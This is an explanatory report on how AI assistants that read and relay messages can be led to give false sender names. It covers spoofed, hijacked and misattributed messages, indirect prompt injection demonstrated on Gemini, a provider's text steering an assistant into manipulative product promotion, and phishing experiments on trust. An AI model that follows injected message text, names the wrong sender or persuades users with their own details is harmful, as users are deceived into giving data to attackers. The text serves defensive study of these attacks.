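# False senders and AI assistants: how trust in contacts and notifications aids social engineering

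## How AI assistants read and relay messages from contacts

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri can read the messages that reach a person's phone or inbox and relay them as speech or short text on the screen. Someone who is driving or cooking can ask about new messages and hear who wrote and what they wanted. The statement of who sent a message is called its sender attribution. People use it to decide how to respond. For example, they might send a file to a manager but not to a stranger. A false attribution is therefore useful to anyone who wants to deceive them.

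In social engineering, an attacker deceives a person, or an AI agent acting for one, into doing something harmful instead of breaking software. Apple (2025) describes it to customers as an attack that relies on "impersonation, deception, and manipulation". It is hard to defend against because the victim takes the harmful step, using their own account and permissions. Apple warns app developers that their software can't distinguish a genuine intention from a coerced one. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get a password, money or a click, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target.

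### From the sender's app to the assistant's summary

Helen manages a small accounts team. In an ordinary message, she tells Marta, who works for her, that she is running late and that Marta should start the meeting.

Helen's app sends the message through a network, which identifies her only by a phone number, an email address or an account on some service. The network can often verify that the message came from that account, but not that Helen typed it. Email also has a display name, which the sender's own mail program writes, so the sender can set it to anything.

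The messaging app on Marta's phone turns the identifier into a name. If Helen's number is in Marta's address book, the app typically shows the name Marta saved, such as "Helen Ward" or "Boss". If it isn't, the app shows the number or a profile name that the account's owner chose. The same spot on the screen can therefore show a name that Marta entered or one that a stranger made up.

Next, the app posts a notification. In the standard layout, according to Google's guide for developers, Android supplies the app's name, and the app supplies the title, the text and the large picture, which is usually a contact's photo. Conversations have their own template, and Google's *Notification.MessagingStyle* says the app provides each message's text, time and sender. Android therefore relies on the app to identify the sender.

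Up to this point, the sender's name and the message travel in separate fields. When Marta asks Gemini to read her messages, software attached to the language model copies the contents of the waiting notifications into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it composes an answer. The context now holds the sender names, message texts, Marta's question and Google's standing instructions together. The model writes a sentence such as "Helen is running late and wants you to start without her", and a speech program reads it out.

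When an AI assistant tells a user who sent a message, the model writes the sender's name just as it writes the rest of the sentence. It usually copies the right name, but the network, the app and the address book no longer determine it, so the model can name the wrong sender even when every earlier step identified the right one.

### Which assistants read messages today

Gemini on Android reads text messages from notifications, using a connected feature called Utilities. It can't read or summarise messages directly from the messaging app, according to Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains that a user can ask for all new messages, or only those from one contact, group or app, and then dictate a reply. Gemini summarises long messages and conversations unless the user asks for the full text,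 and it can't yet read voice, image or video messages.

Gemini's access to notifications depends on an Android permission, "Notification read, reply & control", which the user grants to the Google app. Using it on a locked phone requires further settings, including one for sensitive notifications. In *Attacks on Gemini*, the antivirus company Kaspersky points out that Gemini can read the text of any notification an app displays. Anyone who can make the phone show a notification can therefore put text into the model's context, and with SMS that includes almost anyone who has the phone number. The Hacker News, a security news site, notes that Gemini doesn't offer notification reading on iPhones or on the web. Email uses a separate connection, and Google says Gemini also summarises Gmail messages with the user's permission.

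Drivers get similar functions through Android Auto, Google's software for car displays. Google's *Send and receive messages* covers listening to texts from SMS or any compatible messaging app. Google is moving users of its older Assistant to Gemini during 2026. Gemini can summarise several messages that arrive during a drive and help with a reply, according to Google's *Gemini is here for Android Auto*. The older Assistant also offers in-car summaries. Google warns that these AI-written summaries could contain mistakes and lets users switch them off.

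Apple's Announce Notifications feature works through AirPods or Beats headphones. The user turns it on and chooses which notifications it covers. According to Apple's *Announce Notifications with Siri on AirPods or Beats*, Siri then reads out new items from Messages and supported third-party apps, listens for a spoken reply, and repeats the reply before sending it. Users can also reply this way in cars with CarPlay.

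Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, also summarizes notifications. Apple says the summaries help users scan for key details, for instance when a group chat is busy. During testing of iOS 26, the technology site 9to5Mac reported that summaries appeared in italics and that only those from news apps had an extra line attributing them to Apple Intelligence, so a summary of a friend's message was marked only by italics.

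Siri AI goes further than either. Apple announced this rebuilt assistant in June (Apple, 2026) and released it to the public on 14 September. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, and answer questions about whatever is on the screen. Apple's examples include finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a confirmation number in an old email, so a message can enter the assistant's context long after its notification has gone. Developers can add content from other apps by connecting it to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still labels Siri AI a beta. The assistant requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later. It launched in English and was not initially available on iPhones in the EU.

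### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are numbers that represent words and pieces of words. Google's standing instructions, Marta's question and the text of five notifications all reach the model in that one sequence. Special tokens mark the boundaries between these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. A trained model tends to follow that ranking, but nothing in its construction enforces it.

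Unlike a database, a language model has no separate channel for data. A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will treat the name purely as data, even if someone has typed a command into the name box. A language model cannot simply ignore the text of a message either, because it has to process the text to summarise it.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker puts the text in a message, web page or calendar entry instead of typing it into the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition, in which instructions in untrusted content influence an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content".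 Helen's message, for example, has the authority to affect what the assistant tells Marta about that message, but not what it tells her about anyone else's.

Security writers mostly expect the weakness to last. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, calls it a fundamental property of current models, which in his view have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data". Kaspersky says that models will always have trouble with the distinction and that there is no reliable fix. This milder claim seems more accurate, since current models often ignore instructions in a document. But they don't always ignore them, and an attacker who can send messages freely can keep trying.

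Prompt injection can help a false sender even when the assistant only reads and relays messages. The injected text only has to change one sentence of what the assistant tells its user, who then takes the action the sender wants. Much of the worry about prompt injection, however, concerns agents, which are assistants that also act, for instance by replying to messages or making payments.

### Three trust relationships

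When Marta hears that Helen wants a file, she relies first on Helen. They have worked together for years, Helen is entitled to ask for files, and her requests have been reasonable. Marta also relies on her phone, because in her experience a notification under a messaging app's name has always meant that a message arrived in that app from the person it named. Finally, she relies on the assistant to relay the right words under the right name, as it has before.

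Each of these is sensible on its own, but they cover different things. Marta knows a great deal about Helen from their history, but that doesn't help her judge whether Gemini copied a name correctly. A single spoken sentence doesn't separate the two. If it contains Helen's name, Marta trusts the request as she trusts Helen, whoever wrote it. Extending trust in one source to content that came from another is called trust transfer.

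Research on AI security has tended to concentrate on the user's trust in the assistant. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an outside provider controlled only the text attached to its own product. That text was enough to steer an otherwise well-behaved assistant, built on GPT-5, into promoting the product with reasons drawn from the user's own details. Acceptance of the product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral text. Six language models played the users, so the figures show that the steering worked in simulated conversations, but not how many people would have accepted the product. The experiments also didn't include friends or colleagues. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, argues that vendors' safeguards have to take account of the trust users place in people and sources outside the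 AI system, because an assistant that reads messages draws on that trust.

### Three kinds of false sender

Suppose Marta's assistant tells her, "Helen wrote: please upload the client accounts to my shared folder before noon." Helen doesn't want this, and the folder belongs to a thief. The thief could have made the assistant say this in three different ways.

To write to Marta under a **spoofed name**, the thief opens a new messaging account, enters "Helen Ward" as the profile name and adds a photo from the company website. The app shows the profile name it received, the notification repeats it, and the assistant reads it out. The assistant relays the notification accurately, but the name was already false when the message reached the phone. The same is true when a thief imitates Helen's number or email address instead.

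With a **hijacked account**, the thief has Helen's password or phone and writes to Marta from Helen's real account. The message comes from Helen's number, shows the name saved in Marta's address book, and appears below months of real conversation. All of its technical details are accurate, but Helen didn't write it.

In a **misattributed message** attack, the assistant tells Marta about a request from Helen that Helen never sent. The thief writes to Marta from an unrelated account, without using Helen's name or account, and the notification shows the sending account correctly. The message contains an injection that makes the assistant attribute the request to Helen. Misattribution can also happen without an attacker, when a model summarizing several conversations attaches a sentence to the wrong person.

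In a misattributed message, the thief doesn't need to know who Marta's manager is, whereas somebody spoofing a name has to choose which name to imitate. The assistant can supply the name itself, because its context contains the names of people who really did write to Marta along with the thief's text. SafeBreach demonstrated this on Gemini. Such a message is a blind forgery. The thief has less control over the name, since the assistant might pick Helen or it might pick Marta's dentist, but can send the same text to any number of strangers without researching them.

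### Listening without looking

When an AI assistant relays a request that appears to come from Helen, Marta can look on her phone for evidence of who sent it. If the assistant misattributed the message, the request won't be in her conversation with Helen. A spoofed name is harder to catch, but the message will often be in a new conversation with no history, perhaps under a number she never saved. If someone has hijacked Helen's account, looking at the phone won't help. Marta would need a second-channel check, which means confirming the request by another route, such as phoning Helen.

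Marta loses most of that evidence when Gemini relays the message by voice. She hears a name and a sentence once, with no number, photo or earlier messages. She could ask Gemini to read the message in full, but the same model would answer with the same injected text in its context, so she still wouldn't be checking the original independently.

SafeBreach reasons that people ask an assistant to read notifications aloud mainly when they can't pull down the list and look for themselves, for example while driving. Apple designed Siri's announcements to play only while the phone is locked and its screen is dark. The Hacker News judges that a driver would find a spoken request from a manager hard to second-guess, and SafeBreach expects most victims to comply. Both are judgements about how people would behave, since SafeBreach tested the assistant but reports no trial with listeners.

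## Arguments for why a familiar sender persuades people and assistants

Marta might comply for several psychological reasons when she hears that Helen wants the client accounts. Some depend on Helen, some on the assistant, and one on Marta's general habit of believing what she hears, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

### Why a person might comply

The oldest of these ideas is source credibility. People tend to find a message more persuasive when they think its source is knowledgeable and honest, and Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this by controlling which source their subjects saw. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of evidence, found that credible sources usually persuade more, although credibility can sometimes be a liability. On this theory, a request under Helen's name would be more persuasive to Marta if Marta considers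 Helen knowledgeable and honest.

But Marta's message has two sources, since the assistant is passing on what Helen supposedly wrote. Online news often has two sources as well. In an experiment with 231 people, Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011), in *Source cues in online news*, varied the credibility of both a story's original source and the site that carried it. Readers who cared about the story weighed both sources, while the others relied mostly on the site, the source nearest to them. If assistants work the same way, Marta would judge a half-heard message in the car mainly by her trust in Gemini. The analogy is loose, though, because a friend whose message comes through an assistant is the distant source, whereas a friend who shares news on social media is the nearest source and the news outlet is the distant one (Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss, 2019).

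In truth-default theory, the sender's name plays a smaller role because people accept what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*). Levine's favourite example comes from experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect an imposter, so their accuracy at detecting the deception is near zero, compared with about 54% when researchers ask people to judge who is lying.

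A forged message from Helen is also a lie about who sent it. But on Levine's theory, Marta would believe a stranger too if nothing seemed odd. The familiar name helps the thief mainly by removing a trigger for suspicion, because a request for the client accounts would seem odd from an unknown number but not from Helen.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival account, in which people who lack reliable cues make an educated guess from the fact that most communication is honest. The two accounts make the same prediction on an ordinary day, but different ones if Marta learns that forged messages have become common. She should then doubt every message a little more if she guesses from base rates, but if she believes by default, she should keep believing each message until something makes her think of deception. A warning can do that, but Levine reports that warnings reduce but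 don't eliminate the bias towards belief, and that suspicious people also disbelieve more honest messages.

Some research suggests that people online are too sceptical rather than too trusting. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But asking people whether a news item is true already raises the possibility that it's false, and Levine's theory is about what happens when nobody raises it. The finding is therefore probably a poor guide to how someone would judge a manager's request heard once while driving.

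Marta might do as Helen asks even while half doubting the message. The psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* describes seven principles of persuasion, and two of them fit a message from a contact especially well. The first is liking, which makes people more willing to say yes to someone they like, so a thief who uses Helen's name benefits from Marta's liking for her. The second is commitment, the wish to act consistently with what one has already said or done. Commitment is harder to exploit, because a reminder about the accounts Marta promised works only if she promised them. A thief sending a blind forgery doesn't know whether she did, and a wrong guess could make her suspicious.

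Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, and a good track record encourages it. If the assistant has read Marta hundreds of messages correctly, she has little reason to compare the next one with the screen. This bias has nothing to do with Helen, so Marta would make the same mistake with a message misattributed to her dentist.

The theory that computers are social actors also attributes the persuasion to the assistant, but on the grounds that people automatically treat machines as they treat other people. In the original 1994 experiment, a computer tutored participants and then praised its own performance. Participants who rated the tutor on the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite. Each group had only 10 people. Heyselaar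 (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 in both groups.

Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs only with technology that is still new to people, so it might still hold for a talking assistant. *One size fits all?* is less encouraging for the theory, since it found that people didn't show robots the consideration they show other people. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, the theory also requires enough social cues, because otherwise people see a machine as a mere conduit for information. Seeing Gemini as a conduit wouldn't protect Marta, because she would feel that she was hearing from Helen directly.

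Two variations of Marta's situation would help tell these theories apart. In the first, a stranger takes Helen's place. In the second, Helen stays, but Marta reads the original notification herself.

| Theory | A stranger asks instead of Helen | Marta reads the notification herself |
|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | Less persuasive | Less persuasive if the assistant had added credibility of its own |
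| Truth-default | About the same, unless the stranger's name makes her suspicious | About the same |
| Liking and commitment | Much less compliance | About the same |
| Automation bias | About the same | Fewer mistakes, because she has to judge for herself |
| Computers as social actors | About the same | Less persuasive, because nothing seems to be speaking to her |

### What a name is worth as evidence

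Marta isn't being foolish when she relies on a name. Names are usually good evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how good:

*odds that the request is real, after hearing "Helen" = odds before × (chance of hearing "Helen" if it is real ÷ chance of hearing "Helen" if it is fake)*

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

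Suppose Marta receives three fake requests for client accounts for every real one. Before she hears a name, the odds that a request is real are 1:3. Helen usually makes these requests, so a real one has a 60% chance of coming from her. A thief who has to guess a name has a 1% chance of choosing Helen's. Her name is therefore 60 times as likely to come with a real request as with a fake one, which raises the odds from 1:3 to 20:1. After hearing Helen's name, Marta can be 95% sure that the request is real, up from 25%.

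Now suppose a stranger can make the assistant attach a name to any text. The real requests haven't changed, but fake ones carry Helen's name more often.

| How fakes get their names | Chance that a fake says "Helen" | Likelihood ratio | Odds, real to fake | Probability that it's real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves guess | 1% | 60 | 20:1 | 95% |
| One fake in ten uses Helen's name as often as real requests do; the rest guess | 7% | 8.7 | 2.9:1 | 74% |
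| Every fake is a blind forgery, and the assistant picks one of five names at random | 20% | 3 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Every fake uses Helen's name as often as real requests do | 60% | 1 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Every fake says "Helen" | 100% | 0.6 | 1:5 | 17% |

In the fourth row, the name gives no evidence either way, so Marta is as unsure as she was before she saw it. In the last row, "Helen" is more typical of a fake than of a real request, so the name counts slightly against the request being real. If the forgery is blind, the name keeps some value as evidence, because the assistant might have picked the dentist instead.

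In the second row, only one fake request in ten uses the new method, but the probability still falls by 21 percentage points. The drop depends on how common the method is among fake requests, so forgeries could be very rare among Marta's messages as a whole and still make her name unreliable evidence for this kind of request.

If Marta hasn't heard of misattributed messages, she will keep trusting the name as much as she always has. In the fourth row, she would be 95% confident in a request that warrants only 25% confidence. Other evidence is still useful, such as whether the request fits what she knows of Helen's work. Levine argues that people detect lies much better when they can draw on prior knowledge and check facts than when they judge by someone's manner.

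### How an agent judges a request

An agent that can upload files for Marta faces a similar decision. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyse it using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. The theory holds that whether it's appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. Patients expect their doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, for example, but not with their employer. Five parameters describe each norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them to cover any action that an agent takes. For the request to Marta, they would be:

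- **Sender:** whoever originated the request. The agent takes this to be Helen, but it's the thief.
- **Receiver:** whoever gets the result, here the owner of the shared folder.
- **Subject:** whoever the information is about, here the clients.
- **Information type:** the data or action requested, here an upload of the accounts.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which the action is allowed, here Marta's standing instruction to send Helen whatever she needs.

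A forged sender is a false value for the first parameter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think many prompt injections work by supplying a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. They give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that mentions the department head's approval. The agent needs to know whether that claim is true, which is a different problem from detecting a hidden command. In Marta's case, a single false value is enough to do the harm, because her standing instruction applies to Helen, and anyone who passes for Helen gets Helen's permissions.

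The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, examined all 45 attack tasks in two standard tests of agent security and, for each one, constructed an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would want the same thing done. Forwarding a login code to an outsider is an attack in one of the tests, but a user might well want to send a code to a trusted partner. Knowing the sender isn't enough either, because trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction it contains, as Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context*. For example, Helen may be entitled to the client accounts but not to Marta's password.

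There is also evidence that models are bad at tracking who is speaking, even when the surrounding software labels the speaker correctly. These labels give each stretch of text a role, such as the user or a tool (which covers emails and web pages an agent has fetched). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put identical passages under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. The researchers then labelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The models seem to have identified the speaker mainly by how the text sounded.

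This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected text registered least strongly as the user's to 70% when it registered most strongly. These experiments covered roles, not named people, so they don't show that a model would attribute a text to Helen because it sounds like her. A blind forger couldn't imitate her style anyway.

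### Must an agent either admit forgeries or block real requests?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some genuine requests. An agent that accepts claims it can't check will act on false ones, but rejecting all such claims means sometimes rejecting true ones. Even if the agent identifies all five parameters correctly, an attacker can still mislead it about whether the action is legitimate. In their example, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming would serve the user well if the client exists.

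The paper's appendix contains a short proof. Suppose that in one situation Helen really wants the accounts, and that in another a thief has produced the same evidence. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so it must upload the accounts with the same probability, *p*, in both. It makes a mistake with probability *p* in the thief's case and 1 − *p* in Helen's. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that always uploads the accounts or never does, with *p* equal to 1 or 0, is certain to get one of the two situations wrong.

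The argument depends on the premise that the agent has the same evidence in both situations. This premise fails if software outside the model can verify the sender. The agent then has evidence that one request came from Helen's account and the other from an unknown number, and it can treat them differently. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and state that their theorem doesn't prove that every deployment contains pairs of situations the agent can't tell apart, which makes the result much weaker than the paper's title might suggest.

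Verification helps more against some kinds of false sender than others. When a model misattributes a message, the notification already names the right account, and the model has failed to use that evidence. The impossibility argument therefore gives no reason to think that misattribution is unavoidable. Software can catch many spoofed names by checking whether the message came from the number saved for Helen. But a message from Helen's hijacked account passes verification, so it looks identical to one she sent herself.

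Other claims, such as the one about the waiting client, may also remain uncheckable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer the case for verification by arguing that an attacker can keep inventing new contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them. This is a serious worry for an agent that handles all of Marta's business, but much less so for an assistant that only reports who wrote to her. An agent can also often get more evidence by asking Marta, who can phone Helen. This takes time, but the delay usually does less harm than sending the accounts to a thief. The proof leaves out this difference because it counts mistakes without weighing how much harm each one does.

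### Is separating data from instructions the right aim?

Many researchers think the basic fault is simply that models don't separate instructions from data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) take this view in *ASIDE*, and regard email as a clear case because software can identify which text came from an email and always treat it as data. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Their method applies a fixed rotation to those numbers if the token belongs to data and leaves them unchanged if it belongs to an instruction, so the model can distinguish the two from its first layer onwards.

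They tested this on fairly small models, without training them against attacks. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, which is a real improvement but far from a guarantee. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further by labelling each token's origin and using the label to constrain how information flows through the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also describes stronger separation as a major research direction, but warns that the labels have to affect what the model does "rather than merely decorative".

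Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that useful agents have to act on what other people write. An agent that ignored everything in an email would also ignore a genuine approval for a refund. They also found that a model trained to resist injections could still be poor at judging what its user had authorised. Their objection holds for agents, but not for an assistant that only reads messages aloud, which loses nothing by treating every message as data because it never needs to obey one.

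False senders are a different problem, because the sender's name is also data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, distinguish trusted data, such as the sender field that an email service fills in, from untrusted data, such as the body of the email. In the attacks they study, a model mistakes part of the untrusted data for trusted data, and may then believe that a different person wrote the message. It continues the user's task using false information, without following any instruction from the attacker. Against agents with state-of-the-art defences, these attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for injected instructions.

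So a model could separate instructions from data perfectly and still name the wrong sender. It would also need to separate the sender field from the message, which are both data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that their method could mark more than two kinds of text, but they leave this to future work.

Others doubt that training or redesigning the model will ever be enough to stop prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged person tricks into using its privileges for them. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a sophisticated injection to spotting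 a lie, often without the necessary context, and also advises designers to limit the damage a successful injection can do.

The privilege rule works only if something reliable establishes whose text the model is reading. If the model decides for itself, a thief who successfully impersonates Helen gets her privileges. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that software outside the model should enforce who may give instructions, with cryptographic proof of origin where feasible. Even then, a false report could persuade Marta to upload the accounts herself.

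## Experiments on people: messages from contacts and messages relayed by an assistant

Experiments can test whether Marta would really send the accounts. Since 2005, researchers have studied part of this question by sending people messages that appear to come from someone they know. Research on what people accept from an AI that works for them is much newer.

### A friend's name against a stranger's

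In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent students the same harmless phishing email, under a friend's name for some and a stranger's name for others. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports that 72% of the students who saw a friend's name entered their university password on a website that didn't belong to the university, compared with 16% of those who saw a stranger's name.

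The team found the friendships with simple programs that collected tens of thousands of relationships from public information on social networking sites. They matched these against the university's address book to make sure every target was a student there, as their ethics approval required. The targets were 18 to 24 years old, and the team chose them for how much they had revealed about themselves online. Jagatic and colleagues wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students, so the rates may not apply to all students.

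Each email carried a false sender's address, so the experiment tested spoofed names. The link led to a site that asked for a username and password, though its web address clearly wasn't the university's. The university's login service checked each password, so the researchers could count the valid ones without storing any. The stranger was an invented person with a university email address, and the researchers think this may explain why as many as 16% complied.

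The message succeeded with 349 of the 487 students who saw a friend's name and 15 of the 94 who saw a stranger's. The 95% confidence intervals are 68% to 76% and 9% to 23%, so even at the low end of the first and the high end of the second, the friend's name was about three times as effective. The paper doesn't describe how the team divided students between the two groups, but ordinary differences between students are very unlikely to explain a gap of 56 percentage points.

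Many victims kept trusting the site. After a successful login, it displayed a false message that the server was overloaded and to try again later. Some students returned and re-entered their passwords, in extreme cases more than 80 times, although the address bar showed the wrong site every time.

77% of women entered their password, compared with 65% of men. Men responded more to a woman's name (68%) than to another man's (53%), while the sender's gender made almost no difference to women. First-year students were slightly more vulnerable than final-year students, though that could be chance. Differences between fields of study were larger. When the email used a friend's name, 36% of technology students entered their password, compared with at least 67% in every other group. None of the 17 science students emailed under a stranger's name responded, compared with 77 of the 96 emailed under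 a friend's name, but 17 people are too few to show that science students are immune to strangers.

In a further test, the message was meant to look like one forwarded from a group of friends. Because of a coding error, students instead received an email that they appeared to have written themselves, with someone else's name on it. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their password.

The wording was the same in both main groups, so the sender's name caused the difference in results. The experiment can't show whether source credibility or truth-default theory better explains the effect. A third group with an expected but unfamiliar sender would have helped to separate the two. Jagatic and colleagues mention such a test at the West Point military academy, where 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a colonel who didn't exist. The cadets only had to click, a much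 smaller step than entering a password, but an unfamiliar name can evidently work when the rank and the topic fit.

### The dispute over consent

The university's ethics committee let the experiment go ahead without the students' consent, because warning them would have changed their behaviour. In the Indiana Daily Student's *Students go phishing for user info* (2005), Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, compared the experiment to studying whether people help someone who has a heart attack in the street, which is impossible if they know about the study. The team explained the experiment to participants afterwards and set up a website for anonymous comments.

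The experiment involved 921 people who received emails and 810 whose addresses the researchers used as senders, according to the version of *Social Phishing* published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2007. Of these 1,731 people, 30 complained to the campus support centre and seven asked the team to exclude them. Most of the 440 comments on the website were supportive, but the critics were angry, and some wanted the university to fire or expel the researchers. Some people whose names the team had used had a different grievance, because they heard from puzzled friends and thought a virus had infected their computers.

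The researchers say they coordinated extensively with the university's IT policy and security offices. But the Indiana Daily Student's *Phishing experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (2005) reported that they hadn't told University Information Technology Services beforehand, and that some students were frustrated by how little help they got at its support desks. Both accounts could be true if news of the experiment never reached the support staff.

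Nobody who commented on the website admitted entering a password. Many insisted they never would and said they were writing on behalf of friends. Jagatic and colleagues conclude that surveys probably underestimate how often phishing succeeds. This matters for later research because several newer studies measure only what people say they would do.

### Strangers who pass for friends

Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, recruited 1,255 people, mostly students in Germany, for a supposed survey of their internet habits. In January 2014, they sent the participants a message with a link to photos from a New Year's Eve party. The sender was fictitious and had a common German name, such as Sabrina Müller. Of the 975 people who received the message by email, 20% clicked on the link, compared with 42.5% of the 280 who received it on Facebook.

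Of the 117 people who explained why they had clicked, 34% mentioned curiosity, 27% said the message fitted their situation, and only 16% (19 people) thought they knew or might know the sender. One participant assumed that the message came from a friend who happened to be called Sabrina. Such recipients took the sender for someone they knew, much as the assistant does in a blind forgery, but this depended on the sender's name happening to match that of someone they knew.

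About half of the 502 people who explained why they hadn't clicked said they didn't know the sender. Only three mentioned that dangerous messages can also come from people one knows. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) similarly found that people who were careful with email, for instance about unknown senders, were less susceptible to phishing. Caution about strangers therefore seems to be useful protection, but a message sent under a contact's name bypasses it.

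Benenson and colleagues warn against telling people to be suspicious of everything, because this would slow down anyone who processes many messages at work. They admit that they have no direct evidence of how such training affects people's work.

The gap between Facebook and email is hard to interpret because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. An earlier experiment by the same research group had the opposite result, with 56% clicking by email and 38% on Facebook. Its messages addressed people by first name, which Benenson and colleagues suspect made the emails more believable. A friend's name may greatly improve an attacker's chances, but if they are right, a stranger who knows little more than the recipient's first name could still get more than half of recipients to click.

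Habit may matter more than a trusting nature. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier phishing research, including an experiment in which habitual media use and a heavy email load strongly predicted who was susceptible. In another experiment it reviews, a phishing email deceived 32% of participants, and their general disposition to trust didn't predict who was deceived. Marta's trust in Helen is more specific than a general disposition, so it may still matter. But these results suggest that a busy person may respond before thinking about the sender.

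### Which details make AI-written messages convincing

Language models have made it easy to write a different phishing message for every target. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) investigated which details are worth including. They asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write up to eight phishing emails for each of them. The participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

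| What the model knew about the participant | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Personal details helped, but not dramatically. Only the emails that used a coworker's name and a project clearly did better than the most basic ones on both measures.

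Most of that improvement seems to involve the coworker. When the model had the coworker's name, it wrote 300 emails in which another named person mentioned the coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47% of them. The published percentages imply that participants would have opened the link in only 12 (21%) of the 58 emails that didn't use the name this way, a lower rate than for emails based on the workplace alone. The model decided which emails mentioned the coworker, so something else about the emails could explain the difference. More importantly for Marta, no email claimed to come from the coworker. Francia and colleagues tested strangers who mention a familiar person, which is a weaker trick than posing as that person.

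Participants also explained what made the most and least convincing emails seem real or fake. They mentioned personal details 329 times, and two-thirds of the time the details made the email more believable. In the other mentions, the details were usually wrong or too vague. One participant dismissed an email about lesson plans because the job didn't involve any. When participants mentioned the channel, it nearly always made them suspicious (58 of 62 mentions), for instance because they would have expected a phone call. The requested action usually did too (123 of 161), especially if the email asked for a password. Tone could make an email more or less convincing, but stock phrases and flattery made it less so.

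An assistant would hide some of these clues. Its summary may drop a stock phrase or an odd greeting, and someone listening in a car might not notice which app the message came through. The request and any wrong details remain. A blind forger can't include the personal details that make a message more convincing, but leaving them out also avoids getting them wrong.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found a much larger effect, but made a different comparison. They had 70 people rate either phishing emails that AI models wrote using public Instagram posts or real phishing emails from an industry database. Average suspicion, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.75 for the AI-written emails and 4.44 for the real ones. The people who rated the AI-written emails also rated some ordinary business emails, which they found slightly more suspicious (3.11).

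The raters weren't the people the emails targeted, so they could judge whether a birthday greeting sounded natural but not whether it was the recipient's birthday. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, wrong details were a common reason for disbelief, so the real targets might have caught mistakes that the raters missed. They might also have found the correct details more persuasive. The difference between 2.75 and 4.44 shows that AI models write more plausible emails than many criminals do, but it's a poor estimate of how many targets would be deceived.

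### When the agent itself has been compromised

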